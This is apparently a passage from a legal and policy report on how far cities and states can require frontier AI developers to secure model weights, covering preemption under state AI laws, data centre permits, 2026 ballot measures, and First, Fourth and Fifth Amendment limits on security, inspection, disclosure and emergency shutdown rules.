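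California's constitution grants home rule, which lets a city or county pass ordinances within its borders as long as they don't conflict with state law. San Francisco therefore needed no specific permission to regulate AI companies until the legislature intervened. The city's charter also lets it override state law on "municipal affairs" such as its own elections, but the theft of a model by a foreign government is very unlikely to count as one.

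In Texas, home-rule cities have broad powers under their charters, while counties have only the powers the state has delegated, according to Husch Blackwell's *Regulatory Consistency Act Would Bring Sweeping Changes for Local Governments in Texas*. Texas counties generally can't even zone land. The 2023 act that Husch Blackwell describes also stops local governments from regulating in fields that certain state codes already occupy. If a local rule violates that ban, a company it harms or threatens can sue, and so can the company's trade association, under a provision quoted in a later Texas bill.

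In 2025 Texas added an AI statute to one of those codes and barred local rules on the use of AI systems. Abilene, which hosts a large data centre campus built for OpenAI, could argue that a rule on guarding model weights doesn't regulate "use", but it would probably have to defend that argument in court.

### What the three frontier laws leave to cities

California's SB 53, as enacted, preempts any "rule, regulation, code, ordinance, or other law" that a city, county or local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 if it is "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" and concerns "their management of catastrophic risk". A local duty to protect model weights would normally be preempted, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model.

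The wording still leaves cities and counties some room to regulate. An ordinance on the locks and alarms of every large data centre, whoever used it, would not be specific to frontier developers. San Francisco could also write rules for companies whose models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though this is an odd result because foreign spies want those models' weights least. If the city required the barred safeguards from frontier developers on the grounds that it was only protecting trade secrets, not preventing catastrophe, a judge would probably treat this as an evasion.

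Illinois leaves local governments less room to regulate. Section 35 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". This prevents home-rule governments, which include Chicago and most other Illinois cities with more than 25,000 people, from regulating those models. Smaller places generally have only the powers the state grants them. The section has no start date and isn't limited to catastrophic risk.

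The section's ban on local regulation covers only frontier models, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) seems too broad in describing it as prohibiting local governments from regulating AI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* also deleted a sentence that would have stopped home-rule governments from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. Chicago can therefore probably still require a shop to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot, though it can't set rules for how a frontier developer protects its model weights.

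New York City is the local government best placed to set its own rules. The RAISE Act doesn't bar local rules, and under the New York State Senate's amendment, its duties add to those "imposed under other law". The legislature rewrote the act after SB 53 became law and copied much of SB 53, but left out its clause limiting local rules. The state's highest court also held in 2025 that a state climate law didn't displace the city's own limits on emissions from buildings. The city could therefore try to require every frontier developer with an office there to report stolen model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt.

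Developers would answer that the state has created a detailed scheme and an office to run it, and that legislators deliberately removed thefts that hurt nobody. The city seems to have the slightly better argument, since California and Illinois have shown that a legislature can easily bar local rules when it wants to.

Enforcing such a rule might be harder than defending it. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias each year. In December 2025 the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations at 32 companies. The city had found one at the same companies. Checking the security of model weights would be much harder than checking whether a company had published an audit.

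California and New York give local officials a small part in handling incidents. Both states require a warning within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, and it can go to any police or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", which might be a city police department. New York's new office may also pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". California's list of who can receive reports includes the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but no cities.

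### Permits for data centres

Zoning rules determine what an owner may build on a piece of land. For a large or disruptive project, many cities and counties require a special permit, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions. Since March 2025, new data centres in Loudoun have generally needed individual approval from the county's elected board. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) counted more than 100 local governments that had enacted bans or restrictions by August.

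A permit could plausibly require fences, vehicle barriers, cameras, guards and locked server halls. It could also require an emergency plan agreed with the local police and fire departments. Many data centres already report their diesel fuel and battery acid to local emergency planners under a 1986 federal law. A city could add a procedure for escorting firefighters, because an evacuation makes it easier for a thief to enter a server hall.

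Cities also have inspectors, who visit construction sites and check that finished buildings comply with the building and fire codes. None of the three state frontier laws provides for officials to visit data centres. But city inspectors know about wiring and sprinklers, and a building code gives them no reason to look at what is stored on the computers.

Zoning conditions have to concern the use of the land. A requirement to build a guardhouse clearly qualifies. A rule about which employees may open a file of model weights has much less to do with land, and a court might well reject it even where state law doesn't bar local AI rules. Conditions work best when they are set before construction. Once a building is lawfully open, its owner can usually keep using it under the old rules, so a new ordinance would not apply to most of the data centres that now hold frontier weights.

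The company that needs the permit may not be the AI developer. Ballotpedia describes a $15 billion campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that Vantage is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The city's agreements with Vantage could cover physical security at the campus, such as doors and fences, but only OpenAI decides how it handles its model weights at every site where it uses them.

Even so, a permit gives a city more leverage than a fine. Many California cities can punish a breach of an ordinance with at most a $1,000 fine or six months in jail. Refusing to let a $15 billion campus open would cost its owner far more.

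### Local purchasing and the city's own AI

A city can put security terms in its contracts, much as a federal agency can. It could refuse to buy a model unless the developer protected the weights to SL3, accepted an independent assessment and reported thefts within 72 hours. SB 53 probably allows a term about the product the city is buying, because it looks like an ordinary purchasing condition.

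A city that refused to buy anything from developers whose security fell short would look more like a regulator. In 1986 the Supreme Court took that view of Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. That case concerned federal preemption, but a California court could reason the same way about SB 53.

Few cities spend enough to change how a frontier developer works, and many buy AI through another company. In 2025 San Francisco gave about 30,000 city workers access to Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model. The city could negotiate with Microsoft, but OpenAI would have little reason to rebuild its security for one of Microsoft's customers. Cities could gain bargaining power by agreeing on shared contract terms.

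A city also has nearly full control over the technology its own departments use. In the November elections, voters rejected automated licence-plate readers, according to Reason's *Midterms 2026* (2026). Similar rules could stop a police department from using an insecure AI product, but they wouldn't affect the product's other customers.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Thirteen of the measures asked voters to allow or support data centres (Montminy, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), although CNBC described all 41 as restrictions. Voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of the 41. The table groups the results from Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026).

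| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full or partial ban | 17 | Approved |
| A six-month pause | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| A non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Approved |
| A non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, land-use approval or negotiating terms for a particular site | 6 | Defeated |
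| Extra review of certain developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land, noise and the strain on local grids. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also reports concern about pollution and anger over utility bills. State legislatures have had similar priorities. *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (North Dakota Legislative Council, 2026) lists trends in taxes, moratoriums, secrecy agreements, electricity costs, community benefits and land use. None of these topics concerns the security of AI models.

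The measure in Grove City, Ohio, is the closest to a model for security rules. According to Bonatesta, voters there must now approve any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. The measure also sets enforceable standards for a project's effect on the community. A city could require a security plan as part of similar standards. Residents could also propose that requirement themselves, since 31 of the 38 measures counted by September reached the ballot by petition. But a local initiative generally can't do what state law forbids the council to do, so it wouldn't get around SB 53.

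Thresholds based on size also address complaints about electricity better than they address the risk of theft. Many of the bans and pauses apply above 25 megawatts, which would cover a large training cluster. But a two-terabyte copy of the finished weights fits on a pocket-sized drive, which its owner could keep in an ordinary office that needs no special permit.

### What a permit could do with the sample duty

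Suppose a county with full zoning power, in a state that does not bar local AI rules, wrote as much of the sample duty as it could into a new data centre's permit.

| Part of the sample duty | What the permit could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights to a set standard | Guards, barriers and controlled entry to server halls | Network security, and copies in other buildings |
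| Admit government inspectors | Visits by building, fire and police officials | Checks of the computers by people who understand them |
| Report a theft within 72 hours | Reports of break-ins at the site | A theft over the internet, which the building's owner may never hear about |

The developer could also train its next model in another county, or rent computers from a company that already has a permit. Even if it stayed, it would probably copy the finished weights to other data centres to serve customers. A thief could then ignore the well-guarded building and attack the least secure of the others, where the county has no authority.

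### What a state would have to grant

California would have to amend SB 53 before San Francisco could impose the whole sample duty, and Illinois would have to amend Section 35 before Chicago could. Virginia would have to expressly give its counties the power by statute. In New York, a clear grant of power would spare the city a lawsuit over whether the RAISE Act allows local rules.

A statute permitting a city to require security would also have to let it regulate the developer as well as the owner of the building, inspect the developer's computers, demand reports of thefts and impose penalties large enough to deter violations. The statute would also have to fund specialist staff and exempt security plans from public disclosure, because a thief could use them to find the model weights. Illinois already exempts the emergency energy plans that its municipalities can require by ordinance.

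A state could avoid differing local standards by writing a single standard and letting local agencies enforce it. California does this for hazardous materials. It certifies local agencies, often county health or fire departments, to inspect businesses under state rules. Under a similar system for model weights, local officials could check the doors, guards and emergency plans while state specialists examined the networks. California could authorise these inspections in all its counties, but not in places outside the state, such as Abilene, Texas.

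## Constitutional rights that limit security mandates

A legislature with full power over a subject can still write a law that violates someone's rights. The first ten amendments to the Constitution restrict the federal government, and courts apply most of these limits to states and cities through the Fourteenth Amendment. Companies can claim rights to free speech, protection from unreasonable searches, fair procedure, and payment for property that the government takes. A statute could probably impose all three parts of the sample duty without violating these rights, but it would need careful drafting.

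### Guarding secret weights and banning open ones

A developer that keeps its weights secret isn't using them to communicate, so a rule about storing them is much like a rule about bank vaults. The developer could object that isolating the weights makes it harder to share them with outside researchers. The government would answer that the developer had already chosen to withhold them from almost everyone, and a court would very probably agree.

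The same rule would be far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if it covered developers that publish their weights. A developer can't publish weights and also protect them from copying, so the rule would in effect ban open models. Whether the First Amendment allows such a ban depends on whether publishing weights counts as speech and how strictly a court reviews the law.

| Kind of law | What the government has to show |
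|---|---|
| An order or licence requirement that stops speech in advance (a "prior restraint") | Courts presume that it is invalid, though strict procedural safeguards can save a licence requirement |
| A restriction aimed at what the speech says | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny") |
| A restriction on speech for reasons unrelated to what it says | It serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") |
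| A requirement to disclose plain facts about a product or service | It reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| A law that doesn't affect speech | It has a rational basis |

### Is a file of weights speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) began when Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both the program and his paper about it.

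The court ruled for Bernstein. It distinguished source code, which programmers write and read, from the object code that a computer runs. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the court treated it as expression. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do. The court replied that expression doesn't lose its protection because it has a practical function.

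The licensing rules also failed on procedure. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court had held that a licensing scheme for speech must set a short, fixed time limit, provide quick review by a judge, and require the government to go to court and prove its case. Under the encryption rules, officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was turned down couldn't go to court.

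The ruling is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). But other courts have followed its reasoning. In the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an Ohio law professor could freely export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to export it electronically. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code and that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Those reasons can include national security, but the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

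More recently, the Third Circuit gave publishers of code less protection in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned a state ban on giving unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover code with a purely functional use, and that the publisher has to show an expressive use. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who uses it and how, and what it communicates to them. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed file types without explaining what ideas the files conveyed.

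Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court has not yet decided whether to take the case (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

Model weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein points out that even a skilled engineer can't learn what a model does by reading its billions of weights, and that people use weights mainly to run the model. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats distributing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write, read and discuss. A security law that stopped researchers from publishing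 their training methods would therefore be harder to defend than one that restricted only weights.

An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Researchers also study published weights to learn how models work, but studying an object, such as a jet engine, doesn't make it speech.

Publishers of open models have a better argument based on their users' rights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper because a state can burden speech by burdening the tools people use to produce it. A model is such a tool, at least if its answers are speech. One of the first judges to consider whether they are speech doubted it, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) sharply criticises that view. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users'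 rights if it stopped them from using a model, but he notes that most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

### Writing a rule on publication

A legislature can avoid most of this dispute by limiting the security duty to nonpublic weights, as the FRONTIER Act does. It should put any ban on publishing the most dangerous models in a separate section, so that a court can strike down the ban without removing the duty to secure nonpublic weights. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told federal officials that the First Amendment may require them to tailor any rules for open models.

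Mark and Scher think a licence requirement for releasing models could survive a constitutional challenge if it had clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government had to justify a refusal. An export licence requirement for publishing weights would have trouble meeting those conditions, because the Export Control Reform Act rules out most court review.

The sample duty's threshold of 10^26 operations also helps, because it doesn't depend on what a model says. A law that applied to models able to explain how to make a pathogen might face strict scrutiny. The government could still rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, but that case concerned help given directly to such groups, not publication to everyone. Neutral wording wouldn't save a rule that officials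 used to punish criticism, as a federal judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic.

An order blocking publication of AI research would be the hardest to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge did block a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that predictions about AI would meet Stewart's standard without hard evidence.

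### Inspectors at the data centre

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has applied it to safety inspections of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing contractor refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the back of his shop without a warrant, and the Court sided with him. But an inspector can get this kind of warrant without evidence of wrongdoing, by showing a judge that the agency picked the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every large data centre once a year.

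Businesses in a few closely regulated industries have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law aimed at car theft. For such inspections, the Court required a substantial government interest, a need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute that limits when inspectors may come and what they may examine.

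In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court kept this exception narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand, and a hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck the rule down, 5–4, because hotelkeepers could not take their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The Court noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

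A developer would argue that frontier AI is nothing like these industries, because the first state law on frontier models took effect only in January 2026 and because developers' data centres hold trade secrets and customers' private conversations. The government could reply that storing a model that can break into company networks is dangerous, as mining is, whereas the Court saw no serious danger in running a hotel. That argument is reasonable, but a legislature shouldn't rely on it for its whole inspection programme when a warrant procedure would add so little burden.

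For a routine inspection, a statute could require the agency to send a written demand describing the systems it wants to examine. The statute could give the developer five days to bring an objection to an administrative judge, and penalize it only if it lost and still refused. It should also require the developer to preserve its access logs in the meantime, since a company hiding a theft would have reason to delete them. Where surprise matters, the inspector could get a warrant from a magistrate without telling the company. Officials could still enter immediately in an emergency, such as someone copying the weights at that moment.

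The statute should also limit what inspectors may examine. They need to see doors, network settings and records of who opened the weights, but usually not what customers typed into a chatbot.

The Fourth Amendment may still apply when private auditors do the inspecting. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, because the government had done so much to bring the tests about. A developer could make the same argument about a compulsory audit, especially if the auditor hands everything to the state. The argument is weaker against the Illinois law, because the company picks its own auditor and the state receives only a report.

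### Theft reports and public risk statements

The First Amendment can bar the government from forcing a company to speak, as well as from silencing it. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerned his own services.

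The Court declined to extend *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court ruled 5–4 that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, but said it was not questioning ordinary health and safety warnings.

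*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the case a frontier developer would be most likely to cite. California required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined terms such as "hate speech" and "disinformation", and the state would publish the reports. The Ninth Circuit held that this probably compelled companies to express opinions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and ordered the lower court to block that part of the law.

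The sample duty's theft report should survive a constitutional challenge because it requires only facts about the company's own property: when and how somebody copied the weights, and what the company has done since. A developer might object to calling the event a "critical safety incident", which sounds like an admission. The agency can avoid that objection with a form that doesn't label the event.

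Confidentiality also helps, but only to a limited extent. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to reports that California had promised to keep confidential, because the law made companies judge whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Coleman (2026) cited the case in a presentation to Kentucky legislators as a warning against requiring subjective disclosures. A theft report is therefore safe mainly because it is factual, and a confidential form asking for the company's opinion of the danger to society would be riskier.

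The public safety plans required by the state frontier laws are more open to a compelled-speech challenge. A developer could argue that it has to give its views on catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree bitterly. The state could reply that the company is describing its own product and practices in its own words, not its editorial judgements about what other people post. The state seems to have the better argument, particularly about the clause on weights, which requires the company to describe only how it protects them. Legislators could reduce the legal risk further by requiring a company to report which tests it ran and the results, without making it adopt the state's opinion of what those results mean.

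### The first ruling on an AI disclosure law

xAI is testing these arguments against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. The company argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. It also calls the law too vague, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports.

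On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). That suggests a developer challenging a security report will need to identify the specific secrets it would lose. The judge didn't declare the law constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

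xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November but had published no decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* urges the court to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. If the court agrees, its reasoning would probably also support published security plans. A win for xAI on free speech would threaten those plans more than it would threaten confidential theft reports.

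### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and a trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker had given safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and Congress had changed what the agency could disclose. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data submitted under a promise of confidentiality could be a taking. The company had no such claim for data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. It also generally couldn't stop the disclosure, because its remedy was to sue for payment afterwards.

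A state can't necessarily avoid the problem by announcing in advance that it will publish everything. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each cigarette brand and let the state publish them. The companies would have had to give up valuable recipes to keep selling a lawful product.

A developer would argue that a description of its defences is at least as valuable as a cigarette recipe. The government could answer that a secret disclosed to an agency in confidence is still a secret, but that depends on the agency's security. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists on free-association grounds. The state had earlier posted nearly 2,000 confidential filings online by accident.

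A security statute should therefore expressly guarantee confidentiality, exempt reports from public-records laws, and let inspectors examine weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and a state could do the same.

Inspection visits are unlikely to count as takings. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally remain valid. The cost of meeting a security standard isn't usually a taking either, because the developer keeps its model and can go on selling it.

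### Shutting down a model in an emergency

The government can't take a company's property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a hearing first. But it can act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize and destroy poultry they believed was rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards and people might fall ill before a hearing could be held.

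Courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act quickly. A developer would point out that a shutdown can cause serious losses for it and its customers within days, and that officials can misjudge a technical flaw. The government would reply that someone using a model to attack hospitals can do irreversible damage in the same few days. Together, these arguments support acting immediately and holding a hearing very soon after.

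The delay after the order is the more likely constitutional problem. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but objected that he could serve all of it before the state ruled on his appeal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a decision could come as late as day 40 of a 45-day order, so a court could raise the same objection. Congress could require a hearing within a week and let the order lapse if the government missed the deadline.

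Due process also requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. The Third Circuit rejected a fair-notice challenge to New Jersey's gun-file law because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact. Whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations is also a question of fact, so the sample duty's scope is clear. An engineer would have much less guidance under a criminal penalty for failing to keep weights "adequately secure." Legislators should reserve prison terms for people who knowingly break a specific written rule or order.

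An order to destroy weights could deprive a developer of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court let Virginia cut down a landowner's cedar trees, without paying for them, because they carried a disease that was killing nearby apple orchards. But cutting down the cedars was necessary to save the orchards, whereas an official can usually make a model safe by moving it to an isolated machine. A statute should require isolation first and allow destruction of the last copy only after a court has heard the developer.
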